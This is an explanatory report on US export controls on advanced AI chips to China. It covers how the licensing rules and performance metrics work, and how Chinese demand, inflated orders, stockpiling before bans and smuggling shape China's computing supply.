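# How export controls on AI chips affect foreign demand, stockpiling and smuggling

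## What is controlled, and the four ways China obtains computing power

Since October 2022 the United States has required a government licence for exports of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) chips to China. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that writes and enforces export controls, has since tightened the terms, loosened them and tightened them again. Chinese companies react to these changes by buying chips before a ban, paying smugglers after it, renting computing power in other countries and ordering from Chinese manufacturers. A rule's effect on China's supply of computing power depends on these reactions as well as on which chips the rule covers.

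### AI chips and their makers

An AI chip is a processor that does many multiplications and additions in parallel, which is most of the work in a neural network. Developers use these chips to train a model, setting its internal numbers (its weights) by running it over large amounts of data, and then for inference, running the finished model for users. They also use many chips for experiments. OpenAI used most of its 2024 computing power for research, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), an American think tank. The largest models now need tens or hundreds of thousands of the latest chips. Carnegie therefore considers the important choice to be how many good chips to sell China, a few hundred thousand or several million.

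Nvidia, the American company at the centre of the controls, designs its chips and has Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) make them. Its H100 came out in 2022 and its H200 in 2024. The H20 is a related but weaker chip that Nvidia designed for the Chinese market. According to *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025), a study of the H200 by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, the H100 and H200 contain the same logic die. This is the piece of silicon that does the arithmetic. The H100 has five stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) beside the die, and the H200 has six stacks of a more advanced kind.

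Factories have limited capacity to make logic dies and high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and to package them together. The Institute for Progress found that every leading American AI chip competes with the H200 for at least one of these inputs, so a large Chinese order for H200s can delay other customers' orders. The same inputs also limit China's own chip production. Huawei, the strongest Chinese chip designer, depends on the Chinese foundry SMIC for its dies and on scarce HBM.

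### What a licence requirement does

Under a licence requirement, an exporter must get BIS's permission before shipping a listed item to a given destination or buyer. American law applies to chips made in Taiwan through the "foreign direct product" rules, which cover goods that foreign companies make with certain American technology or software. BIS wrote one of these rules for advanced computing in October 2022.

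The review policy determines whether the license requirement amounts to a ban. Under a presumption of denial, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) refuses unless the applicant can show a reason for an exception, and few companies apply. Under case-by-case review, it weighs each application. BIS can therefore loosen a control considerably while keeping the chip on the list, as it did for the H200 in January 2026. BIS estimated in its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) that the new policy would bring in 100 more applications a year, because companies are more likely to apply when they have a chance of approval.

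Even an approved licence does not guarantee delivery. The customer must still want the chips, and the Chinese government must allow their import. The Financial Express (2026) reported that Beijing restricted imports of H200 chips after Washington had approved their export.

### Two measures of computing power

BIS needs a number that separates listed chips from unlisted ones. Since 2023 that number has been total processing performance (TPP), which the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) defines as follows:

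TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation, summed over all processing units on the chip

MacTOPS is the peak number of multiply-accumulate operations per second, in trillions. Each operation multiplies two numbers and adds a third, and the formula has a factor of 2 because the industry counts this as two operations. The bit length is that of the longest input to the multiplication. Exporters must use the highest speed the manufacturer advertises, without the shortcuts some chips offer for data full of zeros. If a chip works at several bit lengths, the highest TPP counts. A chip that does 600 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers has a TPP of 600 × 8 = 4,800, as does a chip that does 300 trillion on 16-bit numbers.

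Researchers generally add up different chips in H100-equivalents (H100e). *AI Chip Sales*, a dataset from the research institute Epoch AI, divides each chip's peak 8-bit speed by that of the H100. *How Nvidia's H200 Stacks Up Against Chinese AI Chips and Blackwell* gives the H200 a total processing performance (TPP) of 15,840 and the H20 a TPP of 2,368. Dividing each TPP by 8 gives the chip's 8-bit speed. The H100 has the same TPP as the H200, according to the Institute for Progress, so an H200 counts as 1 H100e and an H20 as about 0.15.

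| Chip | Peak 8-bit operations per second (trillions) | TPP | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 296 | 296 × 8 = 2,368 | 296 ÷ 1,980 = 0.15 |
| H100 | 1,980 | 1,980 × 8 = 15,840 | 1 |
| H200 | 1,980 | 1,980 × 8 = 15,840 | 1 |

A million H20s thus come to about 150,000 H100e, and a million H200s to a million.

Both measures count arithmetic but not memory. This matters little for training, which is usually limited by the speed of arithmetic, but it matters more for inference. To produce the next fragment of a word for one user, a chip running a model with 100 billion one-byte weights has to read all 100 gigabytes from memory and do about 200 billion operations. An H200 reads 4.8 terabytes per second, so the reading takes about 21 milliseconds and the arithmetic about 0.1. If Nvidia cut the chip's arithmetic speed to that of the H20 and left the memory unchanged, its TPP would fall by 85%, but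 the arithmetic would still take only 0.7 milliseconds, so the chip would be barely slower at this task.

Operators narrow that advantage by serving many users at once, because the chip can then use each reading of the weights for many users' calculations. In the same example, arithmetic speed becomes the limit at around 30 simultaneous users on the weakened chip and around 200 on the full H200.

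This explains why published judgements of the H20 differ so much. Tom's Hardware rated it 3.3 to 6.69 times slower than the H100 in AI work, and the upper figure is the ratio of the two chips' TPP. SemiAnalysis' *Nvidia's New China AI Chips Circumvent*, a chip research firm's article on the H20 and two smaller chips for China, found one of the three over 20% faster than the H100 at running language models. H100e also does not capture the difference in memory bandwidth between the H100 and the H200, which is 3.4 versus 4.8 terabytes per second according to SemiAnalysis' *Nvidia Blackwell Perf TCO Analysis*. In November 2026 Epoch AI published an Inference Performance Index that accounts for memory and the links between chips. Most estimates of China's computing power still use H100e, and those that include many H20s understate China's inference capacity.

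### The rules since 2022

| Date | Step | Content |
|---|---|---|
| 7 October 2022 | First chip rule | Presumption of denial for chips at 4,800 or more (operations × bit length) that also exchange data at 600 gigabytes per second or more; in force for chips from 21 October |
| 17 October 2023 | Revised thresholds | TPP of 4,800 or more, or a lower TPP with high performance density; in force from 17 November |
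| April 2025 | H20 licence requirement | Nvidia needs a licence for the H20, and sales stop |
| July 2025 | H20 reversal | The administration agrees to license the H20 again |
| December 2025 | H200 decision | President Trump says Nvidia may sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers |
| 15 January 2026 | H200 rule | Case-by-case review for chips below 21,000 TPP and 6,500 gigabytes per second of memory bandwidth; in force the same day |
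| 16 November 2026 | Remote-access rule | Licence for chips going to data centres that give a Chinese-headquartered company more than 12 million TPP, about 760 H100s; due in force on 19 November |

The two H20 steps are dated only by month because the government dealt directly with Nvidia and did not change the published thresholds. *NVIDIA in Chinese Market*, from the Brussels trade-policy institute ECIPE, describes the July reversal as a bargain that exchanged Chinese rare earths for limited access to American hardware. The date of the last rule comes from the National Law Review (2026), which described the rule after its release but before its scheduled publication. That rule also rescinds the AI Diffusion Rule, a Biden-era system of country tiers that BIS said in May 2025 it would not enforce.

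Nvidia redesigned its products after each of the first two rules. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) restricted a chip only if it exceeded both a limit on arithmetic speed and a limit on the speed of data exchange with other chips. Nvidia slowed the data exchange, kept nearly all the arithmetic speed, and sold the redesigned chips in China as the A800 and the H800. These were compliant chips, meaning chips that a company designs or chooses to fall below the limits in force. An H800 counts as a full H100 in the H100e measure.

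BIS closed that gap a year later. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie, it dropped the data-exchange test and added performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the die in square millimetres. The density test was meant to stop buyers from combining many small chips to match one forbidden chip. For data-centre chips, one of the lower bands starts at a TPP of 2,400, just above the H20's 2,368. Another starts at a TPP of 1,600 with a density of 3.2, and a chip with the H20's TPP falls outside it only if its die is larger than 740 square millimetres. Nvidia could meet that condition because the H20 is a cut-down version of the H100, which has a large die. No limit applied to memory bandwidth, so Nvidia could give the H20 plenty of it.

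The 2023 rule also extended the licence requirement to more countries, where BIS presumes approval unless the buyer has its headquarters in China or another country under an American arms embargo. A Chinese company could no longer avoid the presumption of denial by having chips sent to a subsidiary in one of the added countries. Renting chips owned by others remained largely open to Chinese companies until the rule of November 2026.

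### Four routes to computing power

ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, an estimate by a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, adds up China's supply by the way Chinese firms obtained it:

computing power available to Chinese firms = lawful imports + smuggled chips + domestic chips + rented compute

Lawful imports include compliant chips, such as the H800 and the H20, and anything BIS licenses. They are the easiest to count because Nvidia and its smaller American rival AMD are public companies that report their sales. Smuggled chips are those exported in violation of the rules. They supply most of China's grey market, the domestic trade in foreign chips that arrived outside authorised channels. Nobody reports these sales, so researchers start from court cases and press reports and simulate the rest, with wide margins of error.

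Domestic chips come mainly from Huawei, whose Ascend 910C has a rated TPP of 12,032, or 0.76 H100e. ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese chips reach their advertised speed. The number of chips that Chinese factories can make depends heavily on HBM, which BIS placed under separate controls in December 2024. Rented compute consists of chips outside China that Chinese firms use over a network. The amount of rented compute is the least certain of the four, because cloud companies do not disclose how much of their capacity serves Chinese customers.

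Each chip should be counted only once, in a category that depends on where it is and how it got there. An Nvidia chip lawfully exported to Malaysia and used by a Chinese customer counts as rented compute. An H800 that reached Shanghai in the summer of 2023 counts as a lawful import, while an identical chip that arrived the next year without a licence counts as smuggled. The total measures the stock of chips that firms have accumulated over several years, and ChinaTalk does not subtract those that have since burned out. It estimates that each route supplied more than 400,000 H100e, so a total that omits one will be far too low.

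The routes also affect one another. If BIS licenses 100,000 H200s, lawful imports rise by 100,000 H100e. Suppose the buyers then smuggle 20,000 H100e less than they would have done and rent 10,000 less abroad. China's computing power has grown by 70,000, and the displacement, the part of the newly legal sales that replaces other supply, is 30%. In general:

net addition = newly legal sales × (1 − share displaced)

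Opinions on that share differ. The Institute for Progress argues that American sales displace few domestic chips, because Chinese factories already fall well short of demand and Beijing can use procurement mandates to keep customers for Huawei. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, has argued that keeping American chips out benefits Chinese competitors, which implies that letting them in would take business from those companies. The two claims may apply over different periods, since a shortage of factory capacity limits Huawei's output this year, while losing customers could reduce its investment later.

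The institute's scenarios treat smuggling separately. They assume that Chinese buyers would not need to smuggle Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips if Washington legalised the B30A, a Blackwell model for China, but would still smuggle some if it legalised only the older H200. On this assumption, a legal chip displaces smuggling only to the extent that it is a good substitute for the smuggled chips.

How much a legal sale adds to Nvidia's revenue depends on which supply it replaces. Nvidia or its distributors already sold each smuggled Nvidia chip before it was diverted, so replacing one with a legal sale adds little revenue, whereas replacing a Huawei chip brings in new business. To estimate what a looser licence is worth to the vendor, or how much it adds to China's computing power, we need to know how much the other routes shrink when one opens.

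## How much Chinese firms would buy, and why order books mislead

To estimate what a looser licence would add, researchers need to know how many chips Chinese companies would buy if Washington let them. Published estimates cluster around 2 million H200s a year, or roughly $50 billion. The evidence comes partly from orders, which can overstate demand because companies that expect a shortage order more than they want. By October 2026, Chinese buyers had ordered more than 6 million of one Nvidia card, about twice what Nvidia could reportedly make for the whole world in 2027.

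### Each limit sends buyers to a different chip

When BIS sets a performance limit, a company that wanted a chip above it can still buy the best chip below it. The number it needs depends on the work. The H200 does arithmetic 6.7 times as fast as the H20 but reads its memory only 1.2 times as fast. A company that wanted 100,000 H200s would need about 670,000 H20s to match them for training, but only 120,000 for an inference service limited by memory speed. A tighter limit can therefore increase the number of chips companies order even as it reduces the computing power they get.

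Nvidia's sales in China changed as the export limits changed. It sold the A800 and H800 there until the rule was revised in October 2023. The Institute for Progress estimates that 900,000 H100s and H800s combined were installed worldwide by the end of that year. Nvidia's next chip for China was the H20, with about 1 million made in 2024. The institute estimates 460,000 H20s for 2025 by dividing $5.25 billion of sales by a price of $11,500.

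The April 2025 restrictions added a memory bandwidth limit of 1.4 terabytes per second. Nvidia's next chip for China, the RTX Pro 6000D, has a bandwidth of 1,398 gigabytes per second, just under the limit, according to Asia Financial's *Nvidia's Latest AI Chip For China Finds Few Takers*. JPMorgan expected Nvidia to make 1.5 million of the chips in the second half of 2025, and Morgan Stanley predicted a pipeline of 2 million.

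Chinese companies showed little interest in the RTX Pro 6000D. It cost about 50,000 yuan ($7,000) and provided about 200 gigabytes per second of memory bandwidth per $1,000, compared with roughly 360 for an H20 at $11,000. The RTX 5090, a faster card that Washington had banned from sale to China, was available on the grey market for less than half the 6000D's price. Asia Financial also reported that Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, were waiting for H20s they had already ordered and hoping that Washington would approve the B30A, which was expected to offer up to six times the H20's performance at twice the price.

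The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, then told ByteDance, Alibaba and others to cancel their RTX Pro 6000D orders, according to The Decoder's *China orders Bytedance and Alibaba to cancel Nvidia AI chip purchases*, which cites the Financial Times. The Lithuanian news site diena.lt reported in *Kinija imasi veiksmų prieš JAV technologijų gigantę* that several companies had planned to buy tens of thousands of the chips and had begun testing them. It is hard to say how much of the chip's failure was due to the buyers and how much to the regulator, but even the purchases planned before the regulator intervened appear to have been far below the analysts' forecasts.

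Demand was much stronger a year later for a similar chip, Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500. It performs about as well as the RTX Pro 6000D and costs about $11,400, over 60% more than the older chip did at launch. Chinese customers have ordered more than 6 million, The Indian Express reported in October 2026. Its sources said buyers in 2025 had thought the older chip too expensive for its performance and had expected Washington to allow something better. By late 2026 they had largely given up that hope, and computing capacity was still scarce.

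| Chip | Limit that shaped it | Units |
|---|---|---|
| A800, H800 | Data exchange between chips (October 2022) | No separate count; 900,000 H100s and H800s installed worldwide by end of 2023 |
| H20 | TPP and performance density (October 2023) | About 1 million made in 2024, 460,000 in 2025 |
| RTX Pro 6000D | Memory bandwidth (April 2025) | Forecasts of 1.5 to 2 million; several companies planned to buy tens of thousands |
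| RTX Pro 5500 | Similar in performance to the RTX Pro 6000D | Over 6 million ordered by October 2026; commercial deliveries due from early 2027 |

The last two rows show that demand for a compliant chip depends heavily on what else buyers can get and what they expect the next rule to allow. A forecast based only on the chip's specifications would have been wrong both times. As the limit falls, the best legal American chip comes closer to what Huawei and its Chinese rivals can make, so more of the demand can move to Chinese chips.

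### Estimates of demand without limits

The most detailed estimate, from the Institute for Progress, is that Chinese firms would buy more than 2 million chips in a year if Washington set no restrictions, as reported in *Don't Panic Yet Over AI Chip Sales to China* (Phillips-Robins, 2025). The institute reached this figure by assuming a Chinese share of Nvidia's production, not by asking buyers or adding up their budgets.

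The method comes from the Institute for Progress's earlier study of the B30A. The institute expected Nvidia to make the equivalent of 4.34 million B300s, its best Blackwell chips, in 2026. In the conservative scenario, China buys 26% of that output, its share of Nvidia's revenue before the 2022 controls. In the baseline scenario, it buys 45% because Chinese companies stockpile aggressively, perhaps with state subsidies. The institute based the 45% share on the market for chipmaking equipment, where several American and allied suppliers earned well over 40% of their revenue in China in 2024.

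For the H200 the institute kept Chinese spending the same and adjusted for the worse chip. A dollar spent on an H200 cluster buys about 70% as much training power as a dollar spent on B300s. A B300 also does 5,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second, about 2.5 times as many as an H200, so the same computing power takes more H200s. A rough reconstruction of the conservative case from these inputs is:

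4.34 million × 0.26 × 0.70 × (5,000 ÷ 1,979) ≈ 2.0 million H200s

A 45% share gives about 3.5 million. The institute also allowed for up to $15 billion in Chinese state subsidies, which would raise these figures if they came on top of the companies' own spending.

Most of the uncertainty is in the share. Nvidia has grown enormously since 2022, mainly by selling to American companies that build very large data centres. Applying the old 26% to its 2026 output assumes that Chinese companies would have increased their spending just as fast. The 45% includes chips that companies would buy in case of a future ban, as well as those they would use. Neither share allows for Beijing restricting purchases, although the institute expected the government to reserve some customers for domestic chips.

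Reported orders come to a similar number. Chinese technology companies had ordered more than 2 million H200s for 2026, while Nvidia had 700,000 in stock, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Nvidia sounds out TSMC on new H200 chip order* (2025), a Reuters report based on unnamed sources. At about $27,000 each, 2 million chips would cost $54 billion. Huang has put the Chinese market at about $50 billion a year, which would buy 1.85 million H200s at that price. He has an interest in a large figure because he cites lost Chinese sales to argue against the controls.

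All the H200 figures depend on the price. An eight-chip H200 module was to cost around 1.5 million yuan, compared with 1.2 million for the H20 module. Per H100e, that is roughly 190,000 yuan for the H200 and 1 million for the H20, so companies buying computing power for training had a strong reason to order the H200. Companies buying memory bandwidth had much less reason, since the H200 offered 20% more bandwidth at a 25% higher price. Nvidia could presumably have charged companies training models much more and sold fewer chips.

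The institute's figure agrees with the order book, which gives some support to both because the institute published first and did not use the orders. The support would be stronger if the orders reliably measured what the companies wanted.

### Why buyers order more than they want

*Information Distortion in a Supply Chain* (Lee, Padmanabhan and Whang, 1997) examines why orders vary more than sales. It starts with a shop that can always get as much stock as it orders, at a constant price and with no fixed cost per order. If customer demand is stable, the shop reorders what it sold in the last period, and its supplier can infer demand from its orders. The paper then removes these conditions one at a time. Without guaranteed supply, buyers expect a shortage and order strategically, in what the paper calls the rationing game.

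Suppliers often ration by giving every customer the same percentage of its order. A buyer that wants q chips and expects to receive a fraction f of its order should then ask for:

order = q ÷ f

If it wants 100,000 chips and expects half of what it orders, it orders 200,000. If it expects a tenth, it orders a million.

Suppose that three companies want 100 cards each and the supplier has 150. If each orders 100, each gets 50. If one of them orders 200 instead, total orders rise to 400 and the supplier fills 37.5% of each. The company that exaggerated gets 75 cards and the others get 37 or 38. If all three order 200, each is back to 50 cards, but the order book now shows 600 when the companies want 300. Each company is now receiving a quarter of what it ordered, so to get 100 cards at that rate it would have to order 400 next time.

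Buyers can keep exaggerating their orders indefinitely as long as ordering costs nothing. They stop when they have to pay deposits or fear that the supplier will suddenly deliver everything they ordered. Exaggerating is sensible, because a company that refused to do it would get fewer cards.

*The Bullwhip Effect in Supply Chains*, which the same three researchers wrote for managers, describes how orders surged when Hewlett-Packard rationed its LaserJet III printer. The company's managers could not tell how many of the orders were real. Many resellers cancelled once the company lifted the limits, and the excess stock and unnecessary new capacity cost it millions of dollars. The article also describes how phone distributors who had run short at Christmas in 1992 and 1993 ordered far too many Motorola handsets in late 1994. Motorola reported record earnings for the quarter, but its shares fell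 almost 10% when investors learned how many phones the distributors still had.

In the 1980s, buyers of memory chips ordered the same chips from several suppliers, took the first delivery and cancelled the rest. Chinese AI companies could similarly order both H200s and RTX Pro 5500s for the same data centre, because either order might not be filled. Adding the 2 million H200s to the 6 million RTX Pro 5500s could therefore count some demand twice.

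The H200 orders may also be partly inflated in this way. A buyer who thought Nvidia would ship only from stock would have expected to receive at most 35% of its order. If every buyer had assumed this and inflated its order to match, the companies would have wanted only about 700,000 chips in total. Actual demand was probably higher, because Nvidia had already asked TSMC to make more chips, and buyers who knew this would have expected a larger share and had less reason to inflate their orders.

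### The RTX Pro 5500 orders

ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent alone ordered more than 3 million RTX Pro 5500s, worth over $35 billion, according to The Indian Express. One source said Nvidia had told its partners to expect only 5 to 10% of what they requested. Another said Nvidia could make at most 3 million cards in 2027 for all its customers, partly because it is expected to give much of its capacity at TSMC to newer data-centre chips.

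These two statements describe different constraints. If Nvidia sent every card it made to China, it could fill up to half of the orders for 6 million cards. A fill rate of 5 to 10% means 300,000 to 600,000 cards, so Nvidia would be planning either to sell most of its output elsewhere or to make far fewer than 3 million. The three large companies would receive a total of 150,000 to 300,000 cards and pay $1.7 billion to $3.4 billion.

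Some coverage nonetheless treated the full amount as money spent. Tom's Hardware ran the headline *China's tech giants drop $35 billion on export-compliant Nvidia RTX Pro 5500*, though the article itself gives the expected fill rate. Nvidia had not yet sent out samples, which it promised for December.

What the 6 million orders imply about real demand depends on the share that buyers expected when they placed them:

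| Share buyers expected | Cards they wanted, if they ordered q ÷ f |
|---|---|
| 100% | 6 million |
| 50% | 3 million |
| 10% | 600,000 |
| 5% | 300,000 |

The lowest rows are probably wrong. If every buyer had correctly expected to receive 5% of its order and multiplied the order by 20, each would get the number of cards it wanted, and there would be no real shortage. But one of the newspaper's sources said that the price of the discontinued RTX Pro 6000D had doubled in China, which suggests that buyers are short of this kind of card. It is also unclear whether buyers knew before ordering that they would receive only 5 to 10% of what they ordered.

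The top row is also doubtful. ByteDance planned to spend about 100 billion yuan ($14 billion) on Nvidia chips in 2026 if Beijing allowed H200 sales, according to the South China Morning Post. The orders would cost each of the three companies about $12 billion on average, nearly as much as that budget, for a workstation card that they mainly want for inference. Budgets for 2027 may be much larger, but the companies probably did not intend to pay for all 3 million cards.

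### Evidence that would separate real from inflated demand

Payment terms matter most, because a buyer who must pay for everything it orders has little reason to exaggerate. The Standard's *Nvidia requires full upfront payment for H200 chips in China sources say*, a Reuters report from January 2026, said that Nvidia wanted full payment in advance and allowed no cancellations, refunds or changes. Chinese customers had sometimes been able to pay only a deposit for earlier chips. According to Business Recorder's *Nvidia says no upfront payment needed for its H200 chips* (2026), Nvidia denied the report within days, telling Reuters that it did not require upfront payment for the H200 and would never make customers pay for products they did not receive.

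If the sources were right, H200 orders placed on those terms were close to a firm commitment. They might even have understated demand, since buyers would have borne the risk of Beijing refusing the import. If Nvidia's denial was complete, the orders may have cost the buyers little. The companies also may not have agreed to those terms when Reuters first counted the 2 million.

The press has reported no payment terms for the big RTX Pro 5500 orders. The evidence is somewhat better for one small buyer, Tansun Technology, which disclosed an agreement to buy 20,000 cards. Tansun is listed in Shenzhen, so it would take a risk by misleading investors in a filing. But it warned that shortages and export controls could delay the cards or reduce their number.

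If Nvidia offered more cards and buyers then withdrew their orders, as Hewlett-Packard's resellers did, the cancellations would show that the earlier orders had overstated demand. But Chinese companies also cancel because the government tells them to, as with the RTX Pro 6000D. In January 2026, The Standard reported, Beijing asked some companies to pause their H200 orders while it decided how many domestic chips they must buy with each H200. A fall in orders after such a request is weak evidence of what the companies want.

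Resale prices are harder to distort than order books, because a buyer has to pay them. In December 2025 an H200 module cost more than 1.75 million yuan on the grey market, about 17% above Nvidia's planned price, according to BNN Bloomberg. The price does not show how many buyers would pay that much, and a trader who expects a new ban may pay it without having any use for the module.

A company's capital budget limits how many chips it can buy. At the planned module price, ByteDance's 100 billion yuan budget would have bought about 530,000 H200s, a quarter of the reported 2 million. The other buyers would have needed about 275 billion yuan for the rest. The 2 million figure is therefore large but not absurd, and a full set of budgets for Alibaba, Tencent and the smaller companies would largely settle whether the buyers could have afforded that many.

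Such budgets may include chips that never enter China. The same newspaper reported that ByteDance spent roughly 85 billion yuan ($12 billion) on Nvidia chips in 2025. That is more than twice the $5.25 billion that the Institute for Progress counts for all H20 sales that year, so most of the money must have gone on other Nvidia products. Some of it may have paid for data centres abroad.

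## Buying ahead of a ban

Some Chinese companies buy more chips than they currently need because they expect Washington to ban the purchase later. Unlike inflated orders, these purchases are delivered in full. They raise sales before a ban and delay its effect, but they can reduce sales if Washington later allows the same chip again. In the largest known case, Samsung shipped an estimated 7 million stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to China in the month between when the HBM controls were announced and when they took effect.

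### When buying early pays

A company that buys a chip a year before it needs it bears two costs. The chip loses value as better ones come out, and the company ties up money that it could have used elsewhere. In return it avoids the higher price it would have to pay after a ban. Buying early pays if:

chance of a ban × price premium > obsolescence + cost of capital

Each amount except the chance is a share of today's price, and the premium is what a ban would add to the later price.

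Suppose a chip costs $10,000 today and, with 30% obsolescence, would cost $7,000 in a year without a ban. With capital at 8%, buying now costs $10,800. Waiting costs $7,000 if there is no ban, and $17,000 if a ban adds a premium of 100% of today's price. The expected cost of waiting is therefore $7,000 plus $10,000 times the chance of a ban, so buying now is cheaper if that chance is above 38%.

The premium a buyer would pay for smuggled chips after a ban is hard to know in advance. *Diversion and resale* (2026), Epoch AI's study of chip smuggling, puts resale prices at up to 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price, which suggests a premium of 50 to 100%. A large listed company may refuse to buy smuggled chips at all. It might then have to delay a model or turn away customers, and the resulting loss could exceed the price of the chips.

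| Premium after a ban | Chance of a ban above which buying a year early pays | The same, for buying three months early |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 76% | 19% |
| 100% | 38% | 9.5% |
| 200% | 19% | 5% |

The last column spreads holding costs evenly over the year. It shows why a rumour of a ban within weeks sets off more buying than a general fear of one. Capital costs also affect the decision. At a premium of 100%, a start-up that pays 20% for capital should buy a year ahead only if the chance of a ban is at least 50%.

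The same reasoning limits how much to buy. A company that is sure a permanent ban is coming should buy chips for its future needs up to the point where the cost of holding a chip equals the premium. If holding costs 38% a year and the premium is 100%, that is about 2.6 years' worth of chips.

### Chips in storage and chips in use

These figures assume that the chip sits in a warehouse until the company needs it. A company with spare room and power in a data centre can install it immediately and get some use from it. If a year of that use, minus the cost of electricity, is worth 25% of the chip's price, the net holding cost falls from 38% to 13%. With a premium of 100%, a 13% chance of a ban is then enough to justify buying a year early.

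Chips bought before a ban add to China's computing power only when companies start using them. A company that stores its chips can add capacity later, perhaps long after the ban. If it installs them immediately, it keeps that capacity after the ban but cannot expand, because it has no reserve.

Sales figures include both chips in use and chips held in reserve. ChinaTalk published a second estimate of China's computing power that starts from what Chinese companies need for their known work, which is at least 558,000 H100 equivalents. It reaches 2.8 million by assuming that companies use only 20% of their chips at any time. The difference includes chips in reserve, but also chips that are in transit, between jobs or not yet fully online, so we can't work out the size of the reserve from it.

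### The A800 and H800 in 2023

In late June 2023 the Wall Street Journal reported that the Biden administration might soon require a licence for the A800. Li (2023), in *Four Chinese Internet Giants Said to Order $5 Billion of Nvidia Chips*, reports that a dealer said in the first half of July that the price had risen 20 to 30% in about a week and that everyone was reluctant to sell. Demand for AI is unlikely to have grown that much in a week, so this is fairly good evidence that traders were reacting to the news. By late July distributors were asking 250,000 to 300,000 yuan for an A800 or H800, compared with a little over 100,000 yuan for an A800 earlier in the month. Part of that difference may be because the H800 is a better chip.

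In August 2023 the Financial Times reported that Baidu, ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba had ordered Nvidia chips. According to Inquirer Technology's *China's internet giants order $5 billion of Nvidia chips to power AI* (2023), the orders comprised $1 billion for about 100,000 A800s to arrive that year and $4 billion for processors to arrive in 2024. ByteDance had ordered almost 70,000 A800s for 2024. DatacenterDynamics linked the buying to fears of new restrictions.

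The companies were also buying chips because they were all trying to build something like ChatGPT, which had come out the previous November. Li reported that ByteDance's orders in 2023 may have matched everything Nvidia's commercial customers in China ordered in 2022. Some of that increase would have happened without any threat of a ban.

When BIS announced its new thresholds on 17 October 2023, Nvidia expected to have a month before they applied and tried to deliver some of the chips ordered for 2024 early. The government then told Nvidia that the rule applied to its chips immediately, which Nvidia disclosed on 24 October. More than $5 billion of orders for 2024 were at risk (Lim 2023, *Nvidia wobbles on fear U.S. export rules could force it to cancel*), and most of them probably never arrived. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese customers had received about 121,000 A800s and 116,000 H800s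 by the time sales ended, together equivalent to roughly 155,000 H100s.

Tencent seems to have benefited from the rush to buy. Its president, Martin Lau, told analysts in November 2023 that it had been the first to order the H800 and had one of the largest inventories of AI chips in China (Bloomberg, 2023). He said the stock was enough for at least a couple more generations of Hunyuan, Tencent's AI model. He did not say how many chips Tencent had, and he was speaking to investors who wanted reassurance.

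Smaller companies stockpiled as well. The start-up 01.AI said it had enough chips for 18 months, and the video company Kuaishou had 10,000 A800s. 01.AI paid for its chips partly with money borrowed from its founder's venture capital firm, according to Toh's *Tencent says it stockpiled Nvidia chips but seeks Chinese replacements*. Toh also mentions that Huawei built up a two-year supply of chips before American restrictions hit it in 2020. Reserves of 18 months to two years are below the 2.6 years in the illustration, as one would expect if buyers were not certain of a ban or could not get all the chips they wanted.

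### The H20 in early 2025

The next rush was for the H20. In 2024, ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent began preparing for a ban. In early 2025, they asked Nvidia for about 1 million H20s, roughly a year's supply, ideally by the end of May, according to Nikkei Asia's *ByteDance, Alibaba, and Tencent stockpile billions worth of Nvidia chips*. One executive said that every major Chinese technology company had been stockpiling the chip and that the industry had widely expected the ban.

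Chinese companies ordered at least $16 billion of H20s in the first three months of 2025, according to techpartner.news' *Chinese firms order US$16 billion worth of new Nvidia chips* (2025). Washington imposed the licence requirement in April, before Nvidia could deliver most of the chips. ChinaTalk estimates that China received about 1.5 million H20s between the chip's launch and the ban, and Epoch AI values them at almost $18 billion, or $12,000 each. Analysts cited by Fortune (2025) put shipments in 2024 at about 1 million. That leaves roughly 500,000 chips worth $6 billion for the first months of 2025, a little over a third of the value of what the companies had ordered.

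The $16 billion is a poor measure of the stockpile even apart from the missing deliveries. In March, the server maker H3C warned of an H20 shortage, which gave buyers a reason to exaggerate their orders. Buyers also had new uses for the chips, because DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, had just released cheap and capable models that many businesses wanted to run. Tencent added them to WeChat, its messaging app, in February.

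In the three and a half months before the ban, Chinese companies received about 200,000 more H20s than the roughly 290,000 they would have received at 2024's average pace. This excess is a rough estimate of early buying. It amounts to only 30,000 H100 equivalents, although it is worth more for inference. The true excess could be smaller, because Nvidia sold the H20 for only part of 2024 and because DeepSeek raised demand. It could also be larger, because some of the 2024 purchases were precautionary.

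### Memory and chip dies

Huawei stockpiled chip components rather than finished chips. *Chinese firms stockpile high-end Samsung chips as they await new US curbs* (Yang, Potkin and Freifeld, 2024) reports that Chinese companies, including Huawei and Baidu, had been buying extra high-bandwidth memory (HBM) from Samsung since early 2024. China accounted for about 30% of Samsung's HBM revenue in the first half of that year. By August, the press was reporting that Washington would announce restrictions within the month. BIS announced them on 2 December and required full compliance by 31 December, so buyers had four more months than they expected before the announcement and another four weeks before full compliance was required.

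According to *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, a SemiAnalysis article by Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025), Samsung shipped 7 million stacks to China in those four weeks, out of 11.4 million that it supplied directly in all. The article puts the total from all suppliers at 13 million, enough for 1.6 million of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips. At about eight stacks per chip, Samsung's 7 million would supply around 875,000 chips. At Huawei's rated speed, those chips would provide about 665,000 H100e, three times as much as all the H20s that China bought before the ban.

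This depends on one firm's estimate, and the article also describes Samsung's push as lasting the whole quarter, so the share shipped after the announcement may be inexact. But even half that amount would be a very large purchase for a single month. Samsung had the memory to sell because it had largely failed to win orders from the makers of Western AI chips. Nvidia had no comparable surplus of H20s in early 2025, which helps explain why the rush to buy them delivered much less computing power.

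Huawei also obtained more than 2.9 million Ascend dies from TSMC through front companies, in violation of the controls. A 910C combines two dies, so these would be enough for about 1.45 million chips, close to the number that the stockpiled memory could supply. Discovery could have ended the supply at any time, which gave Huawei the same reason to buy ahead as the threat of a new rule.

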